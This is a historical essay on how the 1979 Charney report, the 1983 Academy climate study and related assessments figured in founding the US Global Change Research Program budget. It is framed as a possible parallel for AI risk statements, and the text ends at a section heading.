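# How Scientific Assessments Helped Found the US Global Change Research Budget, and Whether AI Risk Statements Could Do the Same

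## The research program of 1989–1990 and how Washington funds research

The U.S. Global Change Research Program is a joint effort by US government agencies to study how the Earth's environment is changing and why. The Reagan administration presented it to Congress in January 1989, along with its last budget. The administration of George H. W. Bush proposed a large expansion a year later, and in November 1990 Congress gave the program a basis in law. Nobody had yet measured any damage from human-caused warming, but officials had a series of scientific reports, the best known from 1979, on how rising carbon dioxide in the air would probably affect the climate.

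The climate reports may be partly responsible for the global change research budget, but many people shape a federal research budget, and most of them have their own reasons to want it larger or smaller. Experts now publish findings and statements about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Whether those could also help found a public research budget depends on how much the climate reports contributed and how much was due to other causes.

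### What the program covered

"Global change" covered far more than warming. *Our Changing Planet*, a report by the Committee on Earth Sciences, a group of federal agencies, went to Congress with the January 1989 budget. It listed earthquakes, volcanoes, spreading deserts, acid lakes, the Antarctic ozone hole and the loss of genetic diversity as examples of global change, and described global warming as one important element among others. It sorted the research into seven "science elements": climate and water, the chemical cycles of substances such as carbon and nitrogen, ecosystems, the Earth's past, the solid Earth, the influence of the sun, and human interactions with all of these. Congress chose a somewhat narrower definition in a 1990 law. *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, summarizes that definition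 as changes in climate, land productivity, water resources, atmospheric chemistry and ecological systems that may alter the planet's capacity to sustain life. Under either definition, a finding about carbon dioxide could support only part of the program, and it was no reason to study volcanoes, for example.

Seven agencies did the research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for basic research at universities, and NASA paid for observation from orbit. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration worked on predicting the climate, and the Department of Energy studied how energy use affects it. The Environmental Protection Agency covered ecosystems, the Department of Agriculture covered farming and forests, and the Geological Survey covered the record of past climates.

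None of them drew on a common fund, because there was none. Congress gives money to each agency separately, and the program's staff then add up what the agencies report as their contributions. Officials call the resulting joint budget table a "budget crosscut". The Congressional Research Service puts the total for fiscal 2023 at about $4 billion and notes that the program has no authority over any agency's budget. (By July 2025 the Trump administration had the program under review, and its website was inactive.)

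In its 1989 budget table, the Committee on Earth Sciences counted only research aimed specifically at global change, which it called the focused program. It left out contributing programs, such as weather satellites, which were useful but which agencies had begun for other reasons. The committee expected to move some contributing programs into the focused total in later years. Moving them raises the total without any extra spending, so an increase in the table can be new money, relabeled money or both.

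### One budget year, from proposal to appropriation

*The Executive Budget Process Timeline*, from the Congressional Research Service, puts the start of work on a president's budget about eighteen months before the fiscal year it covers. By that timeline, work on the budget for fiscal year 1991, which began on October 1, 1990, started in the spring of 1989.

The first joint step came in mid-July, when the Committee on Earth Sciences compared the agencies' new proposals with their existing programs and with a list of scientific priorities, according to its *Our Changing Planet* for fiscal 1991. The committee would back a proposal only if the agency's own policy officials had approved it, and it wanted the best existing work to have adequate support before anything new did. Agency representatives then met over several months to agree on a joint recommendation, and reviews of the program continued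 through the fall.

The agencies still had to persuade the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget staff. Agencies normally send OMB their requests in early fall, often in September, according to the Congressional Research Service. OMB's staff review the requests, and its director's decisions go back to the agencies in a step called "passback". An agency that disagrees can appeal to the director and sometimes to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of the Office of Management and Budget in Budget Development* notes that OMB may use passback to change a program's policy as well as its funding. In the global change case, OMB also had a seat on the Committee on Earth Sciences, so it helped prepare the requests it would later judge.

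The result was the request, the sum the president asked Congress for in January 1990. A request is not binding, and money becomes available only when Congress passes an appropriation. Congress does not vote on a crosscut, so the joint table was split up again among separate bills. The USGCRP explained the difficulty in its report for fiscal 2002, when its activities were funded through seven appropriations bills. Many of the accounts in those bills also funded other things, and Congress often did not say how much of an account should go to global change, so the agencies decided afterwards. The committee had anticipated the problem in 1989, when it urged decision makers to treat the program as a single effort even though its funding was divided.

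For any one year, then, the president's request, Congress's appropriation, and the amount the agencies chose to spend on the subject may be three different totals. Some items are easier to follow than the total. NASA had been planning its Earth Observing System, a set of satellites, since the 1980s, and according to the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017), the project got its "start" from Congress in October 1990.

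An authorization is a separate law that creates or continues a program and permits later appropriations for it, but supplies no money. The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes authorization and appropriation as sequential steps handled by different congressional committees. The Constitution requires only the appropriation. The two-step process comes from House and Senate rules and practices, as Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. Permission to fund an activity does not always have to be explicit, because a law that lets an agency carry on the activity generally implies it, as Tollestrup notes in material for the Senate Budget Committee.

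The joint budget could exist for almost two years before the Global Change Research Act of 1990 because the seven agencies already had the legal power to do the research. The Act added duties that would outlast the officials who had started the program. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) lists among these duties a research plan at least every three years, an assessment every four, and yearly guidance from the interagency committee to each agency on its budget request.

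### The advisers and their documents

Two bodies connected the scientists to this process. The first was the White House science office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976. Its tasks, according to the USGCRP's *Program Structure*, include advising the president on budgets where science is an important element. In 1987 its director, William Graham, created the second, the Committee on Earth Sciences. *This far and no further*, a case study of the committee, reports that both OSTP and OMB had begun to worry that the agencies' global change work was poorly coordinated and that the country was getting too little for its money. This was a concern about management, and it did not depend on any view of how fast the planet was warming.

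The National Research Council (NRC) is the arm of the National Academy of Sciences and its sister academies that carries out studies, and it is not part of the government. It appoints a committee of experts for each study, considering both competence and balance. The NRC is independent, but it does not choose every question it studies or fund its own work. For example, it produced *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a study of what makes such assessments useful, under a contract with NASA.

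Three kinds of document come up again and again in this history, and they do different jobs.

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts weigh the existing evidence on a question put to them and say how certain the answer is. The standard example is the Charney report of 1979, in which a small NRC panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated, at OSTP's request, how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The 2007 National Academies study defines an assessment more broadly, as the whole process of deliberation, which need not end in a report. The narrower definition works better for tracing a budget because a report is a dated text that can be compared with the budget documents.

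A consensus statement is a short text that experts sign or adopt to show that they agree, usually without setting out the evidence. In one such statement, scientists who met at Villach, Austria, in 1985 announced that global temperature could rise more in the first half of the twenty-first century than it ever had in human history. The Villach statement is not a pure example, because a full conference report supported it. The same National Academies study credits that report with renewing policymakers' interest, and several congressional hearings followed.

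A research plan lists and ranks the work to be done, sometimes with costs. In July 1989 the Committee on Earth Sciences published *The FY 1990 Research Plan*, which set out its highest-ranked research needs, the new projects for that fiscal year and each agency's role. An assessment can also include research recommendations, so the two sometimes overlap. But a plan is much more useful to an official dividing money, because a range of possible temperatures is not enough to decide whether to buy a satellite or an ocean buoy.

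### What it means to say that a report "justified" a budget

Saying that a report justified the research budget could mean that officials cited it as a reason for spending, that it shaped what the money bought, or that it changed the amount. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true while the other two are false.

Citation is the easiest of the three to show, because one can search budget documents, speeches and testimony for the report. The Committee on Earth Sciences, for example, named two 1986 studies, one by the National Academy of Sciences and one by a NASA committee, among the work the new program would build on. But citation is also the weakest, because an official who has already decided to spend the money will cite whatever respectable report is at hand.

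Showing that a report shaped the purchases requires finding its priorities in the budget and ruling out a common source for both. The seven science elements show why this is hard. The committee developed them in close collaboration with an Academy committee on global change, which is good evidence that outside scientists influenced the program's structure. But agencies and advisers were working on the same ideas at the same time, so agreement between their texts is not enough to establish who persuaded whom.

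The claim about the amount is the hardest to establish because it requires some idea of what the agencies would have received without the report, and the published totals are a poor guide to that. The figure for fiscal 1990 more than tripled between January 1989 and January 1990, but the Committee on Earth Sciences explained in a footnote that most of the rise came from moving several NASA programs out of the contributing category. Even a real increase can have a cause unrelated to climate. The first budget report proposed 36 percent more for the NSF's part of the program, which the committee attributed to a commitment by the administration and Congress to double the NSF's support for university research in general. A climate report may still have affected where in the NSF the extra money went.

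The 2007 National Academies study describes it as "virtually impossible" to separate an assessment's effect on decision makers from the effects of economic, social and political factors. That seems right for the size of the whole budget, but the records can often answer smaller questions, such as whether a research priority appeared in an advisory report before it appeared in an agency's request, or whether an increase was only a change of category.

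Dates can also rule some explanations out. The first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, came out after both of the first two joint requests had gone to Congress. In its finished form it cannot have been a reason for either one, though it could still have influenced what Congress did with the second. The main events fall in this order:

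- 1978: Congress passes the National Climate Program Act, which sets up a program across agencies but leaves each free to submit its own budget, as many did.
- 1979: The NRC publishes the Charney report on the warming to expect from doubled carbon dioxide.
- 1980: In the Energy Security Act, Congress calls for a fuller Academy study of carbon dioxide and climate.
- 1983: The Academy delivers that study, *Changing Climate*.
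- March 1987: OSTP's director signs the charter of the Committee on Earth Sciences.
- January 1989: The committee publishes the first joint budget, for fiscal 1990.
- January 1990: The second joint budget, for fiscal 1991, goes to Congress.
- 1990: The IPCC completes its first assessment.
- November 16, 1990: The Global Change Research Act becomes law.

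## Commissioning a finding before damage can be measured: the Charney report of 1979

When the Academy took up carbon dioxide in the summer of 1979, the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century, as the climate scientist Neville Nicholls recalls in Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change*. But scientists had measured a rise in carbon dioxide, from about 314 parts per million of the air in 1958 to about 334 in 1979. To forecast the warming from such a rise, they needed an estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual increase in average global temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Jule Charney's panel put it at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

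### The JASON study and the synthetic fuels dispute

The alarm came from physicists in JASON, a group of scientists who met each year to advise the government, mostly on defense. In 1977 some of its members began studying climate and held a two-day meeting in Boulder, Colorado. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that the study began without a sponsor. The physicists eventually wrote it up for the Department of Energy, and they admitted in the acknowledgments that each of the scientists who helped them knew far more about the field than they did.

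*The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979) projected that carbon dioxide would double by about 2035 if fossil fuel use kept growing at 4.3 percent a year, or between 2040 and 2060 if it grew more slowly. The JASON physicists built a simple climate model, which gave an average warming of 2.4°C, ranging from 0.7°C at the equator to 10 to 12°C at the poles. They acknowledged the model's weaknesses, above all its poor treatment of clouds, and climate scientists outside JASON thought it too simple. JASON considered the uncertainties too great to justify "far-reaching actions" against carbon dioxide.

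Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who led the study, had worked on climate for much of his career, and he was less restrained in person. According to Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth*, in the spring of 1979 MacDonald and Rafe Pomerance, a lobbyist for Friends of the Earth, briefed the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council and finally Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser and the director of OSTP. MacDonald told Press that coal production would eventually have to end and that synthetic fuels were a dangerous idea.

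Synthetic fuels are liquid and gas fuels made from coal, oil shale or tar sands. They appealed to Americans after the recent oil embargo, and in July 1979 Carter proposed spending $88 billion on them. But MacDonald pointed out that they would produce more carbon dioxide than the country's existing mix of fossil fuels. On August 7 he wrote to Philip Handler, the Academy's president, that he hoped the nation would try to understand the long-term consequences before it committed very large sums to the subsidy.

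People disagreed about how much the plan mattered to the climate. Ruth Clusen, an assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, had suggested that one to two million barrels a day of synthetic fuel would add an insignificant amount, about 1 percent, to the carbon dioxide from all other sources in 1990. George Woodwell, an ecologist at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, did not dispute the figure but replied that there was very little basis for allowing any further aggravation of the problem. They disagreed about whether a small addition to a large problem is acceptable, and no estimate of climate sensitivity could have settled that.

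### Who asked the Academy

Historians disagree about whose request prompted the Academy's study. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, MacDonald attacked the proposed subsidies in the *Washington Post*, and the article caught the attention of Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had recently warned Ribicoff about carbon dioxide, and Ribicoff asked Handler, the Academy's president, for scientific guidance. According to Rich, Press wrote to Handler on May 22, some weeks after MacDonald's briefing, and requested a full assessment.

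The people who carried out the commission support Rich's version. In the preface to *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, the report by Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, Charney wrote that the request came from the director of OSTP. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's Climate Research Board, named the same office in the foreword. That December, William Barbat (1979) also told the government and industry subscribers to his *CO2 Newsletter* (Vol. 1, no. 2) that Press had asked for the study. For the Ribicoff story, Nierenberg and colleagues rely on a later article by Pomerance. The dates also count against that story, because if MacDonald's article was a reply to the plan Carter announced in July, it came too late to prompt a letter in May.

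So OSTP made the request. Ribicoff may well have made one too, which would help explain why the NRC's chairman thought the matter urgent enough to contact Charney directly. MacDonald was involved on either account, and *A Personal Perspective on the Public Policy Implications of the Charney Report* (2009), by one of his former colleagues, also credits MacDonald's briefings with helping to bring about the study.

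It seems unlikely that OSTP ordered the study to justify a research budget. The Department of Energy had already set up a carbon dioxide research program in 1977, and the immediate dispute was over fuel. OSTP was part of the White House and may have hoped for a reassuring answer, since a worrying one could have hurt the administration's energy plan, but none of these accounts records Press's motives.

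### One question and nine scientists

OSTP wanted to know how good the science behind the forecasts was and how much certainty they deserved. Suomi wrote in the foreword that a complete answer would take a long time, because it would mean predicting how much fuel people would burn, how many trees they would cut, where the carbon would go and how a changed climate would affect a generation not yet born. The Academy therefore began by asking only how well scientists could project the climate if carbon dioxide were certain to rise on a known schedule.

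The panel asked what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, which let it leave out both human choices and the fate of emitted carbon. It did not consider itself competent to forecast human society, and an international committee had just reviewed what happens to carbon after it is emitted. Charney and colleagues gave a rough schedule only as background. Carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing at 4 percent a year, and 15 to 20 years later if it grew at 2 percent. If fuel use stayed constant, the doubling would not come until well into the twenty-second century. Human choices could thus move the date by more than a hundred years.

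The group met at Woods Hole from July 23 to 27, 1979, and consulted further over the following weeks. Charney, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had eight colleagues, including the oceanographers Henry Stommel and Carl Wunsch, the climate modeler Akio Arakawa, the planetary physicist Richard Goody, and Bert Bolin of the University of Stockholm.

The panel did not include Syukuro Manabe, at a government laboratory in Princeton, or James Hansen, at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, who led the teams whose climate models it would judge. Both supplied unpublished results, and Hansen also answered questions over a speakerphone on the third day, according to Rich. It was sensible to take evidence from the modelers but leave the judgment to outsiders, since the question was whether to trust the models.

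Suomi explained that the Academy had gone outside his own board hoping to find unbiased viewpoints, and Barbat described the panel as experts with little previous involvement in carbon dioxide studies. Both descriptions are slightly overstated. The original edition of the report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), lists Cecil Leith of the National Center for Atmospheric Research as a member of both the board and the panel, and Bolin had just co-edited the international review of the carbon cycle. Still, most of the people with a stake in the argument were on the board but not the panel. Roger Revelle had been writing about carbon dioxide since the 1950s and had chaired an Academy study of energy and climate in 1977. William Nierenberg had co-written the JASON report.

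The panel had no economists or specialists in farming or public health, which suited its question. Officials from several federal agencies also attended. According to Rich, they sat around the edges of the room and watched, so the government had people who had heard the reasoning behind the panel's estimate.

### From extra heat to degrees

The panel reached its estimate by two routes. The simpler one starts with the extra heat from doubling carbon dioxide. The gas absorbs infrared radiation on its way out to space, so the Earth takes in more energy than it gives off. Charney and colleagues put the difference at about 4 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface and thought this was correct to within 25 percent. Researchers had tested the underlying method directly in the laboratory and indirectly against satellite measurements. The panel also corrected JASON, the physicists whose warnings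 had led to the study. Their figure of 6 to 8 watts was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

The Earth then warms until it gives off enough extra heat to restore the balance. The panel wrote this as

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

where ΔT is the warming in degrees, ΔQ is the extra heating of 4 watts per square meter, and λ (lambda) is how much more heat the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. If nothing changes except the temperature, λ is about 4. But warming changes other things, and some of those changes add to the warming. These are positive feedbacks, and each of them makes λ smaller.

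Water vapor is the largest. Warmer air holds more moisture, and moisture also traps heat. If the relative humidity stays about the same, λ falls by half. Snow and ice come next. They reflect sunlight, so when they melt the darker ground or sea beneath absorbs more of it. The panel thought this lowered λ by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, with 0.3 a likely value. The arithmetic runs as follows:

- Carbon dioxide alone: 4 ÷ 4 = 1°C.
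- With more water vapor: 4 ÷ 2 = 2°C.
- With less snow and ice as well: 4 ÷ 1.7 = 2.4°C.

Allowing for the other uncertainties, the panel put λ at 1.7, give or take 0.8. Dividing 4 by the largest value, 2.5, gives 1.6°C. Dividing it by the smallest, 0.9, gives about 4.4°C, which the panel reported as 4.5°C. The low end is less than a degree below the likely value, and the high end is about two degrees above it. Because λ is in the denominator, an equal error in either direction raises the warming estimate more than it lowers it, so uncertainty about feedbacks leaves more room for warming above the likely value than below it.

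Clouds were the weakest part of the panel's estimate. Low clouds mostly cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin clouds probably warm it by trapping heat. The panel calculated that if clouds at every level increased by 1 percent, the Earth would absorb about 0.9 watts less sunlight per square meter and lose about 0.5 watts less heat. The net cooling of 0.4 watts would reduce the 4 watts to 3.6. Nobody knew whether clouds would increase. Modelers could adjust the clouds in their models to match the observed climate, but the panel pointed out that this did not guarantee the clouds would respond correctly to more carbon dioxide.

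### The five model runs

The panel relied mainly on the second route, which used general circulation models. These computer models divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculate winds, temperature and rainfall at each point. The panel had five runs to compare, three by Manabe's group (M1 to M3) and two by Hansen's (H1 and H2).

| Run | What the model included | Average warming for doubled carbon dioxide | Where the panel got it |
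|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Simplified map, no seasons, no cloud feedback | about 3°C (one hemisphere) | Journal article |
| M2 | Simplified map, no seasons, cloud feedback | about 3°C (one hemisphere) | Manuscript awaiting publication |
| M3 | Realistic map, seasons, no cloud feedback | about 2°C | Personal communication |
| H1 | Realistic map, seasons, cloud feedback | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| H2 | Realistic map, no seasons, cloud feedback | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

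The panel also had results from the British Meteorological Office but set them aside. The modelers there had fixed the sea surface temperature in advance, which largely determines the result the panel was trying to estimate.

The panel found two likely reasons why Hansen's model warmed more than Manabe's. The first was how the models handled the columns of rising air that carry heat and moisture upward. Manabe's model mixed the air only where it was both saturated and unstable, so too little moisture reached the upper atmosphere. In Hansen's model, the columns did not mix with the drier air around them and rose too high. In a test that put Manabe's rule into a version of Hansen's model with fixed sea temperatures, much less water vapor and cloud reached high levels. The second reason was snow and ice, which extended too far toward the equator in H1, leaving too much to melt, and not far enough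 in M1 and M2.

Both errors pushed in the same direction. Hansen's model probably exaggerated the feedbacks and Manabe's probably understated them, so the panel used the two as upper and lower limits. It took 2°C from Manabe's runs and 3.5°C from H1, which it considered the more realistic of Hansen's two. Then it added margins for what the models might have missed. It had found no evidence of a strong cooling effect from low and middle clouds, so it allowed only half a degree on the low side. High clouds worried it more, and it allowed a full degree on the high side:

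- Lower limit: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5°C.
- Upper limit: 3.5 + 1 = 4.5°C.

The panel gave 3°C, the middle of that range, as the most probable value. In Rich's more dramatic version, Arakawa stays up all night in a motel room with the printouts and reconciles Hansen's 4°C with Manabe's 2°C by looking at the ice and snow. Charney did single out Arakawa's careful study of the models for thanks. But two of Manabe's three runs gave about 3°C, and the rising air mattered as well as the ice.

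Each limit of the panel's well-known range depends on one model run, M3 for the lower and H1 for the upper, and neither run had appeared in a journal. In M3, Manabe's group had quadrupled carbon dioxide, so the panel halved the result to estimate the effect of doubling it. Halving had worked for M2, but the panel warned in a footnote that the effect of melting ice might not scale so simply. It called its upper and lower limits "at best informed guesses".

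The Charney report also did not state how likely the warming was to fall within its range. In one place it said the warming "will be in the range" of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and in another it gave 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C. Statisticians traditionally use "probable error" for a band with an even chance of containing the true value, which is a much weaker claim than "will be." The derivation yields no probability, so the range is best read as the considered opinion of nine well-qualified people.

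The panel had better grounds for claiming that the warming would not be negligible. All five runs agreed on that, and so did the simpler calculation, which gave almost the same range, 1.6 to 4.5°C. The two laboratories had built their models independently, but both models left out the heat that ocean currents carry, so their agreement could not reveal an error from that omission. The panel had also looked for any physical effect that could make the warming negligible, and had found none.

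### Why the warming might not show

The panel reached its most awkward conclusion for policy by considering the ocean. Climate sensitivity describes how much the Earth will have warmed once it returns to balance, but does not indicate how long that takes. Modelers had generally assumed that only the top 70 meters or so of the ocean warmed quickly and that the air caught up with this layer in about a decade.

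Charney's panel thought much more of the ocean would absorb heat. Over more than half of the ocean's area, winds drive surface water together and push it down into the layers below at some 10 to 20 centimeters a day. Including those layers made the panel's estimate of the ocean's heat capacity over several decades nearly ten times as large. This extra capacity could delay the full warming by a few decades.

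This made it risky to wait for clear evidence. The warming at any given moment would be well below what the carbon dioxide already in the air would eventually cause. The panel warned, in almost these terms, that by the time people could see a change, they might have made a much larger one inevitable.

The panel expected warming because of measured carbon dioxide, tested radiation physics and the models. Its evidence that the ocean would delay the warming was separate, and came from winds and from chemical tracers that oceanographers had followed into deeper water. The delay was also limited to several decades, so the theory would have been in trouble if no warming had appeared by the early twenty-first century. Both points weaken the objection a skeptic could raise, that the panel could blame the ocean for any absence of warming.

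### What the panel declined to say

Charney's panel said almost nothing about the effects on society. Farmers and cities would be affected most by changes in regional climate, and the models were not "at all reliable" in predicting these. Two models could produce similar averages for a whole band of latitude but quite different monsoons. The panel concluded that the regional changes might well be significant but that nobody could yet project them adequately. It recommended no policy on synthetic fuels or anything else. It identified gaps in knowledge, such as the lack of cloud observations good enough to check the models, but did not propose a research program with priorities and costs to fill them.

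Suomi's foreword is bolder. Suomi wrote that the conclusions might be comforting to scientists but disturbing to policymakers, and added, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The panel had made a physical point, that the warning might come after the change was inevitable. Suomi applied it to policy, and "too late" implies that there is something worth preventing, which nobody on the panel had tried to show. Nierenberg and colleagues object to historians who read the foreword as a call to action. They are right that it proposes no action, even in general terms, but it does argue against a policy of waiting, which the panel did not do in its own name.

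### Hurried and irregular

At a meeting on October 18, chaired by Suomi, members of the Climate Research Board complained that people were treating the report as the board's formal position, although Handler had attached disclaimers when he sent it out. Suomi, the board's chairman, had written the report's foreword, which probably added to the confusion. The members appreciated the effort but disliked the "hurried and irregular procedures" behind it, and wanted the board to participate more fully next time.

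The complaint was about procedure. Nierenberg and colleagues do not say that the board disputed the estimate, and the report had gone through the National Academy of Sciences' usual review by people who had not written it. Outside the Academy, many climate scientists doubted that the models were complete enough to represent the real world. The journal *Science* covered the report more favorably, under the November 23 headline "CO2 in Climate: Gloomsday Predictions Have No Fault".

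OSTP asked for a follow-up study on October 5, before it had been able to examine the first one. It particularly wanted to know how far off the problem was, which the panel's choice of question had left largely open. The first study did not persuade Press either. In April 1980 he objected angrily to a draft report on carbon dioxide by the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office, saying that spreading concern about hazards "so speculative and uncertain" was a disservice to the public.

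Two months later Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which subsidized synthetic fuels and ordered the fuller Academy study that became *Changing Climate*. Nierenberg and colleagues think Congress ordered the study largely because of the JASON and Charney reports. If so, the reports led to more research being commissioned but did not stop the subsidies MacDonald had been warning about. Whether they affected research funding is discussed later.

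The Academy published its answer less than five months after Press's letter, while Congress was still working on the energy bill. The haste weakened the report's standing somewhat, because the board would not take responsibility for the report and readers had to take several unpublished model runs on trust. A slower study could have waited for those runs to be published, but it probably would not have reached a very different number, because there were only two groups of models to compare.

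The panel's narrow scope is harder to judge. It made the panel's answer more credible, since nine physical scientists were speaking about physics, and it kept them out of the dispute over fuel policy. It also made the answer less useful to the people in that dispute. A senator could learn from the report that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by several degrees, but not whether a million barrels of synthetic fuel a day would make a significant difference.

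### How the estimate has held up

Within three years, after two minority findings had caused some concern, the Academy had a new panel under Joseph Smagorinsky consider whether the estimate needed revision. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in 1982 that the panel had reaffirmed 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The review was not entirely independent, since Smagorinsky had been on the Climate Research Board in 1979 and came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which ran Manabe's laboratory.

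The best test of the Charney panel's estimate is the IPCC's latest completed assessment, from 2021. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity is also 3°C, with a likely range (at least two chances in three) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Four decades of work have left the panel's central estimate unchanged and made the lowest values in its range look improbable, but the IPCC's very likely range extends half a degree above Charney's upper limit. The IPCC had evidence that the panel lacked, including a long record of observed warming and much better reconstructions of past climates.

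This accuracy was partly luck. A method that takes one model run for each limit and adds a rounded margin cannot be expected to be correct to the nearest degree. The broader finding was more reliable because it followed from simple physics as well as from the models and did not depend on the exact value.

The temperature record is a looser check. Nicholls, who calls the panel's prediction remarkably prescient, calculated that carbon dioxide rose by about 21 percent and the world warmed by about 0.66°C between 1979 and 2019, as expected if doubling carbon dioxide produces about 2.5°C of warming. But the panel was predicting the warming after the ocean has caught up, which it had not done by 2019, so by that reasoning the true sensitivity should be higher than 2.5°C. Other greenhouse gases also warmed the world over those years, while most air pollution cooled it. The record fits comfortably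 within the panel's range, but it cannot show that 3°C is the correct value.

The projected timing of the doubling has proved less accurate. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose 21 percent in forty years, too slowly to double by 2030, because fossil fuel use did not keep growing at 4 percent a year. The panel had never endorsed that growth rate, and its estimate of climate sensitivity did not depend on it.

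## Saying how certain, how harmful and how soon: the 1983 Academy report and the first IPCC assessment

Charney's panel had estimated how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. A government deciding what to do would also want to know when the doubling was likely, how much harm it would do, what it would cost to prevent, and whether the warming had already started. Answering the last question, which scientists call detection, requires showing that an observed change is larger than natural variation would produce. An Academy committee addressed all of these questions in *Changing Climate* in 1983, and the IPCC did so again in 1990. Both expected significant warming, but neither could yet attribute the observed temperature rise to carbon dioxide.

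### A mandate that came before the money

In the Energy Security Act of June 1980, Congress asked for a comprehensive study of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, including the synthetic fuels it was subsidizing. The study was to cover how these fuels would raise carbon dioxide and the "economic, physical, climatic and social effects". The Academy had been planning a broader scientific study that did not cover economics. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, Senator Ribicoff wrote to the Academy's president about the wider scope in October 1979, and Frank Press of OSTP raised similar questions in January 1980.

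A small group under Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, gave a preliminary answer by letter that spring. Its members expected carbon dioxide to pose divisive policy questions for every country, and they could not yet answer most of them. They wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." This belief supported paying for research and putting off everything else, though nobody had measured how fast the problem was developing or how fast researchers were learning.

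The Academy gave the full study to a new Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee, chaired by William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Congress allowed three years for the study, but the mandate came without funding. OSTP supplied $250,000 to start, and the committee met three times in the fall of 1980 before most of the work stopped. Nierenberg and the committee's executive secretary, John Perry, spent the first half of 1981 lobbying OSTP and Congress for the funding. OSTP approved it on June 26, 1981, and the committee met again in September.

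Nierenberg and colleagues attribute the delay of almost a year to the Carter administration's indifference and the confusion during the change of presidents. The Department of Energy helped end the delay, partly because David Slade, who chaired an interagency committee on carbon dioxide, saw the study as a way to increase American influence over international research.

### Dividing up the problem

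No member of the committee was an expert on the whole subject, so specialists wrote the chapters. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, and Gary Yohe covered emissions, and Joseph Smagorinsky covered climate models. Roger Revelle wrote on sea level, Paul Waggoner on farming, and a panel led by Gunter Weller on detecting climate change. Schelling alone wrote the chapter on the consequences for society. Jesse Ausubel then drafted a ninety-page synthesis, which Nierenberg edited. The members endorsed the synthesis as a group but not the details of each other's chapters.

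The committee's members disagreed most about the carbon cycle. George Woodwell, the ecologist who had objected to synthetic fuels, thought that clearing forests released 1.8 to 4.7 billion tons of carbon a year. Several colleagues thought this was much too high and suspected that plants and soils were absorbing carbon on balance. If Woodwell was right, a smaller share of all emissions was staying in the air, and burning a given amount of fuel would raise carbon dioxide less than most people thought. The committee compromised on a release of about 2 billion tons a year. Later research found that land absorbed more carbon than it released in the 1980s, contrary to the committee's estimate.

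### Putting odds on the date

Most earlier forecasts had extended a single growth rate for fossil fuel use over decades. In *Future Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Fossil Fuels*, their chapter of *Changing Climate*, Nordhaus and Yohe objected that this gave policymakers no idea how precise the forecast was. Newer studies offered high and low scenarios but did not indicate whether the high one had a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred.

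Their own model treated the world economy as a single producer that used labor, fossil fuel and other energy. As fossil fuel became scarcer its price would rise and users would switch to something else. They measured how readily users would switch by

s = 1 / (r − 1)

where r is a number set by the modeler. If r is 0.5, s is −2, which means that a 1 percent rise in the price of fossil fuel relative to other energy reduces the ratio of fossil to other energy use by 2 percent.

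Nobody knew the right value of r, or of nine other quantities, such as productivity growth and the share of emitted carbon dioxide that stays in the air. Nordhaus and Yohe gave each of the ten a low, a medium and a high value, and ran a sample of 1,000 of the 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. They based the spread of the values on the disagreement among published studies, then widened some of the ranges by a little less than half because experts tend to cluster too closely around the current consensus. They called the resulting judgments rough.

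In Nordhaus and Yohe's average case, carbon dioxide reached 600 parts per million, the usual definition of a doubling, around 2070. They gave a one in twenty chance that this would happen before 2035, a one in four chance that it would happen before 2050, and an even chance that it would happen between 2050 and 2100. The Charney panel's background date of about 2030 had become an extreme case. Nordhaus and Yohe expected emissions to grow by only about 1.6 percent a year until 2025, because economists had lowered their forecasts of world growth and rising prices would push users away from fossil fuels.

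The early dates are no longer possible, because carbon dioxide was only around 425 parts per million in 2025. The average case remains plausible. For someone planning research in 1983, the most useful part of the chapter was probably its ranking of the sources of uncertainty. The ease of switching away from fossil fuels came first and productivity growth second. The share of carbon dioxide that stays in the air, which scientists had discussed exhaustively, mattered less than half as much as the ease of switching. Yet the United States was paying for considerable work on the carbon cycle and climate models, and much less on the long-run economics of energy.

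Nordhaus and Yohe warned against turning this ranking directly into a research budget. A large uncertainty may be very hard to reduce, and money may do more good if spent on a smaller one. For example, spending more on research would not make forecasts of productivity growth in 2060 much better.

They also tested taxes on fossil fuel. A tax of $10 per ton of coal, or its equivalent on other fuels, had only a modest effect on carbon dioxide by 2100, even if every country adopted it. They concluded that taxes or regulations would have to be "quite forceful" to make a marked difference, but called the test extremely tentative.

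### How much harm, and what to do about it

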